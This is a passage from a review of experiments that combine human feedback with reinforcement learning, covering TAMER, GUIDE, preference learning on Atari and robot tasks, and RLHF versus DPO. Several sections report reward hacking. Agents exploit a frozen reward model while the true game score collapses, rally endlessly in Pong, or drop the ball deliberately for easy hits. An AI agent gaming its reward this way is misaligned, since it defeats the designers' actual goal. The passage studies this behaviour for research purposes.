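
With the typical trainer's model, several combinations beat both Sarsa alone and the model alone, in total reward and in final performance. With the best trainer's model, only the two methods that steer the agent's choices collected more total reward than an agent that followed the model alone, although other combinations also finished with better policies.

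The feedback also seems to have done more than speed up learning. When Knox and Stone trained Sarsa alone for 1,000 episodes, it still performed worse than nearly all the combinations that had beaten it after 500. This is compatible with the theory. Fading out the advice doesn't change which policy is best, but without advice, a learner that explores too little may end up with a worse one.

The last row of the table shows an attempt at potential-based shaping. Its weak effect suggests that the trainers' feedback was informative about which action to take in a given state, but not about which states were better. Knox and Stone note that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

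The combinations' performance also depended on Sarsa's initial action values. Sarsa alone collected the most reward when these values all started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where a good policy needs up to 120 steps. Every action the agent tries then turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried ones. With human advice, the agent tries the recommended actions first, so their values fall first, and even good actions can look worse than untried ones. Nearly all the combinations worked better with initial values of about −120. Knox and Stone still compared them with the optimistic version of Sarsa, which was the stronger baseline. However, they tried four to six weights for most methods and reported the best, which probably makes the combinations look better than they are.

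### Steering the choice or changing the reward

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the four most successful methods again and added a second task, cart pole, which gives +1 for every step that a moving cart keeps a pole upright. One of the two researchers trained the reward model for the new task. In the formulas, H is the model's prediction and β is its weight.

| Method | Formula | Result on cart pole |
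|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β·H(s, a) | No significant change from Sarsa alone |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β·H(s, a), for both choosing and learning | Met all four criteria, but significantly worse than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β·H(s, a), for choosing only | Met all four criteria |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest H; otherwise choose as usual | Met all four criteria |

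A method meets all four criteria if it beats both Sarsa alone and the reward model alone in total reward and final performance. On mountain car, action biasing and control sharing again met all four with both trainers' models. Reward shaping and Q augmentation beat Sarsa on both measures, but beat the reward model alone only in final performance.

A single choice in mountain car shows why the methods differ. Suppose the car is at the bottom of the valley early in training, with the goal to its right. Sarsa's estimates are −118 for accelerating left, −119 for coasting and −117 for accelerating right. The trainer knows that the car needs a run-up, so the reward model predicts 1.2 for left, −0.3 for coasting and −0.8 for right. (These numbers are invented, but the model's predictions typically lay between −2 and 2.)

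Sarsa alone would go right. With action biasing and a weight of 5, the car compares these scores:

- left: −118 + 5 × 1.2 = −112
- coast: −119 − 5 × 0.3 = −120.5
- right: −117 − 5 × 0.8 = −121

The car therefore goes left. If the value of its next action is −110, Sarsa moves its estimate for going left towards −1 − 110 = −111. The advice influenced the car's choice, but the new estimate does not include any human approval.

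With reward shaping, the car would still go right, because it gets the bonus only after a move. Once it happened to go left, its estimate for that move would shift towards −1 + 6 − 110 = −105. The 6 points of approval are not part of the task reward, so Sarsa has to unlearn them as the weight decreases. Q augmentation guides the choice in the same way as action biasing but also changes the learning step, and its results on cart pole fell between those of the other methods.

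With action biasing, the weight can fade without leaving anything to unlearn. If it shrinks by 2% after every episode, it is about 0.24 after 150 episodes. With the same estimates as before, left would now score −117.7 and right −117.2, so Sarsa's estimates would determine the choice. By then, the car would have had many chances to learn that going left is better.

Knox and Stone conclude that a reward model works best when it affects the agent's choices directly, without changing the action values. Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to a badly chosen weight, which is useful because designers can't usually test many weights in advance. But the evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Designers could not use this form of action biasing with algorithms that adjust a policy without estimating action values.

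### Training while the agent is learning

In these experiments, the trainer had finished before reinforcement learning began. Knox and Stone also developed a version in which the trainer can step in at any time, for example after noticing that the agent has picked up a bad habit. A weight that just shrinks after every episode doesn't suit this version, because the model should have a strong influence in situations where the trainer has recently given feedback and little influence elsewhere.

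They describe each situation by a set of overlapping features, such as ranges of position and speed. Each feature has a trace between 0 and 1, which rises when the agent is in that range during training and decays when training stops. The weight on the reward model is

β = c · (e · f) / (sum of f)

where f lists the strengths of the current features, e lists their traces, and c is the maximum weight. Suppose two features are active with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average of the traces is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. For action biasing in mountain car, c was 100, so the weight would be 90. If both traces fell by half, the weight would fall to 45. Without further feedback, it approaches zero, and the agent learns from the task reward alone.

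Knox and Stone tested this on both tasks. Human training began either in the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 to 25 episodes. In every condition, agents earned more reward on average than with Sarsa alone. The result was least clear for control sharing on cart pole with late training, where agents still earned almost twice as much reward as with Sarsa alone.

However, each condition had only three runs, which Knox and Stone say is too few to show statistical significance. Each run needed its own training session of 8 to 15 minutes, so they could not reuse sessions as they had reused the finished reward models. The trainer was one of the two researchers, and so knew what they hoped to find and how the algorithm responds to feedback.

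They also tested whether it helps to let an agent learn alone before training it. Over periods of equal length, agents with this experience did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. Three runs per group are too few to justify Knox and Stone's claim that the benefit of late training is conclusive. Even if the experience made no difference, all three runs with it would outperform all three without it 1 time in 20 by chance.

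### Neural networks and simulated trainers

The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which could not learn from raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Before any human training, part of the network learned to compress two screen images (51,200 numbers) into 100 numbers. The program also stored all the feedback and trained on it repeatedly, so it needed fewer key presses from the human trainer.

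Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional player's after 15. Two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms and the original TAMER, which had five trainers, learned nothing useful in the same time. But Deep TAMER does not learn from the game score, so the experiment did not test combining a human reward model with a task reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, classifies both versions of TAMER as methods that replace the task reward.

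*DQN-TAMER*, by Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, again uses a task reward alongside human feedback. The agent has one neural network that estimates action values from the task reward and another that predicts human feedback. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, as in action biasing. They tested it in an 8-by-8 maze, with a reward of +1 at the goal and −0.01 for every other step. The agent received feedback only in the first 30 episodes, on about 20% of steps and after a random delay. The combination learned faster than either network alone and remained ahead after the feedback stopped.

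In the maze, a program gave positive feedback for any move towards the goal. The experiment shows that the method can cope with sparse and late feedback, but real trainers also disagree and change their minds. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested its method with eight people and found that they often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar task returns, which a simulated trainer would rate alike. Policies trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones.

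Arakawa and colleagues also built a small robot car that classified its trainer's facial expressions, counting a happy expression as approval and five negative expressions as disapproval. The classifier confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, but the car still learned a good policy. They report no comparison with a car that learned from the task reward alone.

### GUIDE and its 50 trainers

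*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or algorithms. Each trainer rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, which gave a value for every step without key presses.

GUIDE adds this value to the task reward. After ten minutes, the trainer leaves, and a reward model fitted to the ratings supplies the value for another ten minutes. The main baseline was DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, which learned from the task reward alone. Zhang and colleagues also compared GUIDE with an improved version of Deep TAMER and with a detailed reward that experts had programmed.

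All the methods did about equally well on a version of Bowling. GUIDE did better in two maze games, one where the agent finds a treasure and one where it catches an opponent. Its success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. GUIDE's average over all 50 trainers was well above DDPG's and up to 40 percentage points above Deep TAMER's. Trainers who did better on tests of skills such as mental rotation tended to produce better agents. The paper gives the correlation as 7.522, which must be a mistake because a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

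GUIDE uses a form of reward shaping, which Knox and Stone ranked weakest of the four methods on cart pole. Its success suggests that their ranking does not hold for every task and algorithm. In the maze games, the agent earns +10 for reaching its target and −1 for every step before that, so it has no sign of progress until it first succeeds. Human feedback can signal progress before then. After two minutes of feedback, guided agents explored the treasure maze faster than DDPG agents, although the two groups explored at a similar rate by the end.

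The added feedback can also change the agent's goal, because GUIDE doesn't reduce the feedback's weight over time. Each step has a time penalty of −1 and ratings range from −1 to 1, so full approval cancels the penalty (−1 + 1 = 0). This may not matter within 20 minutes of training, when agents are still learning to reach the target. With longer training, an agent could learn to get high ratings from the model instead of reaching the target quickly.

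The comparison with DDPG also does not isolate the effect of the reward model, because the agent learned directly from the trainer's ratings for the first ten minutes, before the model replaced them. To measure what the model added, Zhang and colleagues would have needed agents that continued learning from the task reward alone after the trainer left. Instead, they assessed the model by inspecting its predictions on behaviour outside its training data.

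### Better models from the same ratings

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the second phase more closely. They reused the ratings and the partly trained agents from GUIDE and changed only how they fitted the reward model. Agents then trained for another 15 minutes on Bowling and 50 minutes on each maze game.

Ji and Chen suspected that trainers' standards rise over time. A trainer might rate wandering around the maze at 0.6 in the second minute, when the agent is just starting to move, but at −0.2 in the ninth. A regression on both ratings would predict their average, 0.2, which the trainer never gave. They found many pairs of nearly identical behaviour with very different ratings, especially in the maze games.

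They compared ratings only within five-second windows, so that standards had little time to change. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. They treated two ratings as a tie if they differed by no more than 5% of the scale, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs.

With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, this model produced better policies than regression in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than regression in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then let the 50 trainers' models vote on each pair and fitted new models to the results. Voting gave the best policies in both groups, and in the maze games these policies outperformed those trained on the experts' programmed reward.

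These comparisons are more informative because the agents had the same history and differed only in the reward model. They show that how designers process ratings can affect the final policy. But agents in the voting condition benefited from 50 people's feedback, while those in the regression condition used one person's. Ji and Chen checked this by fitting a single model to everybody's ratings. That model did better than voting on Bowling but not in the maze games. Because the ratings came from the original experiment, the study is not independent evidence that human feedback beats the task reward.

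### Known scores and small groups of trainers

A programmed score can be used to measure both how fast an agent learns and how good its final policy is. Designers who can program a score for success can often also program a reward for partial progress, which provides a demanding baseline. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) included both kinds of programmed reward in a robot task with 12 participants. The human feedback came from brain signals that indicate when a person has noticed an error. Agents with this feedback did much better than agents with a sparse reward for success, and nearly as well as agents with a detailed reward that included partial progress. In that task, human feedback therefore mainly replaced the work of programming a detailed reward.

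Repeating an experiment many times doesn't make up for having few trainers. In 2012, Knox and Stone repeated their mountain-car conditions at least 40 times, but always with the same two trainers' models. Their error bars show how much results vary between runs of the algorithm, but give little indication of how well the methods would work with a third trainer. The gap between the best and worst trainers in the original TAMER experiment suggests that differences between trainers can be large.

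Even a large average gain can be uncertain with few people. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts trained a simulated hopping robot with two feedback interfaces. Average reward was 1,043 with the new interface and 648 with the standard one, a gain of about 61%. The new interface did better in seven of the ten sessions, but if each interface were equally likely to do better, this one would still come out ahead in seven or more sessions 17% of the time. The researchers accordingly did not claim statistical significance.

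Knox and Stone's experiment has another limit, which more trainers would not remove. They told their TAMER trainers to aim for the highest possible task reward and graded the agents by the same reward. Such feedback can help an agent reach a known goal, but the experiment cannot show whether it would correct a mistaken one, such as the step count that ignores scraped shelves. Detecting that benefit requires a separate measure of the true objective. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares a task reward with and without a learned human reward, therefore also measures how safely the agents behave.

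## Control experiments in which the human reward model replaces the task reward

When a reward model replaces the task reward, the agent's final behaviour depends on how well the model has captured the task. Researchers usually study this with games and simulated robots that have a programmed score. They hide the score from the agent and use it only to evaluate the agent's behaviour.

To hide the score from the agent, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the points display on Atari screens and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also removed the signals that a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, because the end of an attempt reveals something about the task. The comparisons were then the agent's only information about what to do.

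### From clips to a policy

Earlier researchers had fitted rewards to comparisons on smaller problems. Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks, and RLHF for language models grew out of this work. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
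3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. The rate of further comparisons fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million. In total, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of a 50-million-step run. Contractors took three to five seconds on average per comparison, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

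Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with a synthetic teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true score. They also trained agents on the true score as a baseline.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because the model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually leads to a high reward. The label on a clip doesn't show which step earned the reward, so the model may spread it over the earlier steps. The researchers say that changes in the scale of the rewards, or a bonus used to encourage exploration, could also explain the difference.

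The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true score on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 labels, and eventually came near them on Seaquest and Q\*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never caught up.

In Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true score. An agent earns points by overtaking cars, which it seldom manages by acting at random, so the algorithm learned little from the score. People also rewarded progress towards overtaking. However, the agents trained on human feedback only did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm, does with the true score. The human reward model therefore made up for a weakness in one algorithm, and a designer with access to the score could have switched to DQN instead.

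Human feedback also beat synthetic feedback for a four-legged robot called Ant. The written instructions told raters to look first for a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal, so some of the improvement came from the instructions. The programmed reward included a similar bonus for standing upright, but it was less effective.

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Tasks like these are the main reason for replacing the task reward, but they provide the weakest evidence because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

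In further tests with a synthetic teacher, Christiano and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. On the robot tasks, training the reward model on comparisons between clips worked much better than training it on each clip's true total reward, even though the totals contain more information. The researchers attribute this to the widely varying scale of the totals, which makes them hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. They also tried choosing the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

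### Adding demonstrations

From comparisons, an agent can learn only about behaviour that appears in the clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore gave the agent a few recorded games by an expert player. The agent first imitated the expert and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. In some runs, the program also created comparisons by marking clips of the expert as better than clips of the early agent.

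Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations mattered most where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without them made no progress because nearly all their clips contained no points, leaving a teacher no basis for preferring one clip to another. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

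The table compares these agents with the expert and with agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on the true score. The learned reward came from 6,800 synthetic comparisons plus the automatic ones.

| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
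| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the true score in two games and worse in seven. Ibarz and colleagues object that the comparison is unequal, since the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's experience while the true score covered all of it. That is a fair defence of how efficiently the method uses feedback, but a designer who already has a reliable score would usually get a better policy by training on it.

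Seaquest shows one reason for the losses. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and these agents never learned to surface. Comparisons did not convey how much more the agent could score by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. A synthetic teacher gives the same answer whether two clips score 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a gap can be inferred only from how often labels disagree, and a synthetic teacher's labels are always consistent.

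The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the reward. On Enduro, the DQN agents of Ibarz and colleagues, trained without demonstrations, scored 1,600 from 6,800 comparisons, while the earlier algorithm of Christiano and colleagues scored 0 from 5,500. On Beamrider, the earlier algorithm did better, scoring 10,000 to DQN's 3,000.

### When the reward model stops learning

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and then left the reward model unchanged. In Pong, some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so they rallied indefinitely. The compared clips came from an untrained agent, which loses many points and wins few. A model fitted to them could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good, in which case no result would earn more reward than an endless rally.

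Ibarz and colleagues found that even a reward model from a successful run can fail in this way. For each game, they took the model from the best run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Having a finished reward model from the start should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed.

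This is over-optimisation, and the theory of coverage explains why a reward model that worked for one agent can fail for another. The comparisons covered the situations the first agent encountered while learning a good policy. The second agent encountered different situations and found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly and that no teacher had compared with anything better.

When comparisons continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the game score, since teachers could rate the new behaviour lower once it appeared in the clips. Their human annotators labelled a new batch of comparisons about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, so an agent could exploit an error in the reward model for a while before anyone corrected it.

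### Starting from bad behaviour

Recent work has focused on reducing the number of comparisons needed. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use bad behaviour, which is easy to produce. They record 50,000 steps of mostly random movement, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and fit the reward model to these labels before anyone gives feedback. The agent then trains briefly on the same data, so that the first clips people see show new behaviour.

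They added this step to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with a synthetic teacher. One of the four was PEBBLE, in which the agent first explores without feedback and the program rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. The table shows PEBBLE's final results as averages of five runs with 95% confidence intervals. The walking, running and balancing tasks have a maximum score of 1,000, while the last two tasks are scored by the percentage of successful attempts.

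| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 534 ± 58 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 490 ± 50 |
| Running | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 705 ± 102 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 ± 229 | 753 ± 105 |
| Open a window | 200 | 34% ± 37 | 54% ± 26 |
| Use a hammer | 7,500 | 10% ± 14 | 66% ± 21 |

Across all four methods, pre-training significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of 36 comparisons, and never made either significantly worse. With two measures tested at the 5% level, chance would produce an average of three or four such results, so it cannot explain most of the improvements. Extra data does not explain them either, because the original methods had access to the same recordings.

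Muslimani and Taylor also tried the method with ratings instead of comparisons. In two-legged walking, the average final score rose from 363 to 931, about as high as an agent reached with the true reward. The method requires designers to know that the recorded behaviour is bad. Learning failed when they used recordings of a well-trained agent instead and labelled them with the lowest reward.

### Learning without a reward for each step

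The standard method has changed little since 2017, and *PrefO2O* (2026) still describes fitting the total scores of clips to comparisons. But comparisons constrain only the totals. A model that scores two steps of a clip as 1 and 3 predicts the same choices for that clip as one that scores them as 2 and 2, yet an agent that learns from individual steps would learn differently from each model.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch makes it hard for the agent to tell which actions deserve credit. Their method estimates the advantage of a whole clip and uses it to update the policy directly. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks.

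*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) goes further by training a policy without fitting a reward model. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It is trained on many tasks and then adapts to a new one from a few comparisons supplied as input. The experiments use a reward to generate the comparisons and grade the results, but the policy never has access to it.

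To test whether a separate reward model is needed, researchers would have to use the same comparisons with and without one, and change as little else as possible.

### Real people and synthetic teachers

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024, excluding work on language models. Only 22 tested their methods on people other than the authors. Zhang, Lan and Zhao note that most studies with live feedback assume a scripted teacher with access to a predefined reward. They propose using a language model as the teacher instead.

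Experiments with a synthetic teacher make replacing the task reward look easier than it is. The synthetic teacher never enters the wrong choice by accident, and it compares clips by their total reward, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Its preferences also match the score that researchers use for evaluation. Real people may differ on all three points.

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained on human comparisons usually performed as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. They often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. On Q\*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

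Ibarz and colleagues found that human feedback worked better than synthetic feedback in one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Their annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. Adding errors at that rate to the synthetic labels did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge, so most of the difference in the other two games must have another cause. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agents sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive.

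Annotators can reasonably disagree with the game's score, for example by preferring that a character stay alive. But nobody wants an agent that drops the ball on purpose or stands still. In these cases, the annotators judged short clips sensibly, but training on the reward model learned from those judgements produced a bad policy for the whole game.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 pairwise comparisons for each task. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward for the same length of time.

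| Task | After first round: people | After first round: synthetic | After last round: people | After last round: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the first round, in which people and the synthetic teacher judged the same clips, the human labels produced better policies on all three tasks, but by the end the synthetic labels produced better ones. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can guide an agent well while its behaviour is mostly random, but have trouble telling clips apart once they all look nearly right. The walking agent trained on human feedback ended up running, with both feet off the ground at times.

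These results suggest that synthetic teachers are a reasonable substitute for human ones when studying early learning, but make the final policy look better than it would be with human teachers. The results may also understate the difficulty of learning from human feedback, because a vote of 50 people removes many of the individual mistakes that would affect a system with one rater per pair.

Muslimani and Taylor obtained more encouraging results with 16 volunteers, 12 of whom each gave 48 comparisons on a pole swing-up task. With pre-training, the average final score was 614 for participants with a background in computer science and 649 for the others, compared with 534 for the synthetic teacher. The researchers told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if neither agent was doing well. On such a simple task, this advice contains most of the information that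 a well-designed reward would.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two agents trained in the same way can get very different scores because of chance events in the game, the initial settings of the network and the actions each agent happens to try. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much this affects published results. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what researchers would have reported from fewer runs.

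Most studies use between 3 and 10 runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing median scores reliably took closer to 50 or 100 runs, and that the published ranking of one pair of algorithms may be backwards. When they compared an algorithm with itself, the two medians could still differ by 20% with 100 runs on each side. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and averaging only the middle half of the scores, because this average varies less than the median. However, with three runs, even their recommended intervals are too narrow.

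The number of runs needed also depends on the statistical method. In an example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), detecting the difference between two algorithms took 30 runs with one kind of confidence interval and as many as 1,000 with another that makes fewer assumptions.

Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game, but their results with real people come from single runs. Single runs can show that the method can work, and a complete failure such as the one on Q\*bert deserves attention. However, they can't establish that human labels are "slightly" worse than synthetic ones. The small advantage of 1,400 synthetic comparisons over the true reward is also uncertain.

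The evidence is stronger for larger effects. In Muslimani and Taylor's hammer task, pre-training raised success from 10% to 66%, and the intervals are far apart. In their window-opening task, the intervals overlap heavily and the difference was not significant. They also found that participants' backgrounds made no significant difference, but the evidence for this is weak. In a second task, participants with a computer-science background averaged 642 and the others 328, but seven people are too few to show whether that gap is real.

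More runs with real people would take a lot of annotation time. Ibarz and colleagues assume that an annotator can label 750 pairs an hour. At that rate, one run with 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours, and 50 runs would take about 450 hours for a single game. Metcalf and colleagues reduced the labelling by collecting twice as many labels as one agent needed in each round and training ten agents on different random halves. Their results therefore reflect some of the variation between sets of labels, but all ten agents depended on the same crowd of annotators.

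## Controlled experiments with language models

Language models usually have no equivalent of a game score, so researchers grade them by asking people, or another language model, which of two answers is better. The earliest experiments compared language models trained on these preferences with ones trained only to imitate good answers. Later experiments kept the preferences the same and varied how developers used them.

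### Human feedback against imitation

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the poster's own. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 20% for an imitation model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries.

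The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and the extra length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their learned reward model with a programmed reward, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. People preferred the summaries produced by optimising the reward model. However, ROUGE is a weak baseline because it predicts people's preferences less well than the reward model does.

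In 2022, Ouyang and other researchers at OpenAI used the same sequence of imitation, reward modelling and PPO to train language models to follow instructions. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) credits this approach with the most successful applications of the time, including ChatGPT and Claude.

When a policy trained with a learned reward model outperforms an imitation model, the gain reflects the combined effect of the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Isolating the reward model's effect requires training two policies on the same comparisons, one with a reward model and one without.

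### Learning from comparisons directly

DPO, the most widely used direct preference method, makes this experiment possible. It starts from the formula for the policy that training with a KL penalty leads towards, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

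where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for the answers it has made more likely. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If a person prefers answer A to answer B, the loss for that comparison is

−log sigmoid(β · log[π(A|x) / π_start(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π_start(B|x)])

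This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes A ten times as likely and B a tenth as likely, the difference becomes 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, the predicted preference rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49. A tenfold change is small for a whole answer, because if A has 40 words, each word has to become only about 6% more likely.

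DPO takes less compute than RLHF because developers don't have to train a reward model or generate new answers during training. In theory, the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and if training finds the exact optimum of each loss.

Xu and colleagues argue that the equivalence between RLHF and DPO holds in only one direction. They prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a given set of comparisons also minimises the DPO loss. This includes policies that exploit errors in the reward model, so doing without a reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. But RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Suppose the starting model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third, and the only comparison prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum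 whenever the second answer has probability zero. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. RLHF with a KL penalty can't produce this policy, because it only rescales the starting probabilities, and the third answer's is zero.

A real language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the KL penalty makes such a drift less likely but still possible. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such answers low.

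### PPO and DPO on the same labels

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies. They included an intermediate method, repeated DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the labels. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the results.

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Average score |
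|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.532 |
| DPO on the original comparisons | 0.611 |
| Repeated DPO on new answers | 0.678 |
| PPO with a reward model | 0.718 |

Repeated DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers, PPO won against DPO in 42% of cases and lost in 30%. Against repeated DPO, PPO won in only 36% and lost in 28%. Much of PPO's advantage over plain DPO therefore seems to come from training on new answers labelled by a reward model, and less from the PPO algorithm.

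DPO did worse on a second dataset, SafeRLHF, where safety took priority over helpfulness. Only 55% of its answers were safe, compared with more than 99% for PPO. The starting model had been trained on different text, so its answers differed from those in the comparisons. Training the model to imitate safe answers from SafeRLHF before applying DPO raised the share of safe answers to 72%, and repeating DPO for four rounds raised it to 99.9%. The dataset's official scoring model still rated the answers from repeated DPO much less helpful than PPO's.

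Xu and colleagues also tested programming problems, using unit test results instead of a learned reward. With a 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 44.4% of the introductory problems, repeated DPO solved 34.2%, and the starting model solved 38.6%. PPO can evidently beat repeated DPO even when neither uses a reward model, so when PPO does better elsewhere, reward modelling is not necessarily the reason. Tuning made a larger difference, as PPO solved only 18.0% of the same problems with a small batch size and without two other refinements.

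Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, covered a wider range of data. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five datasets, using the same labelled comparisons for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

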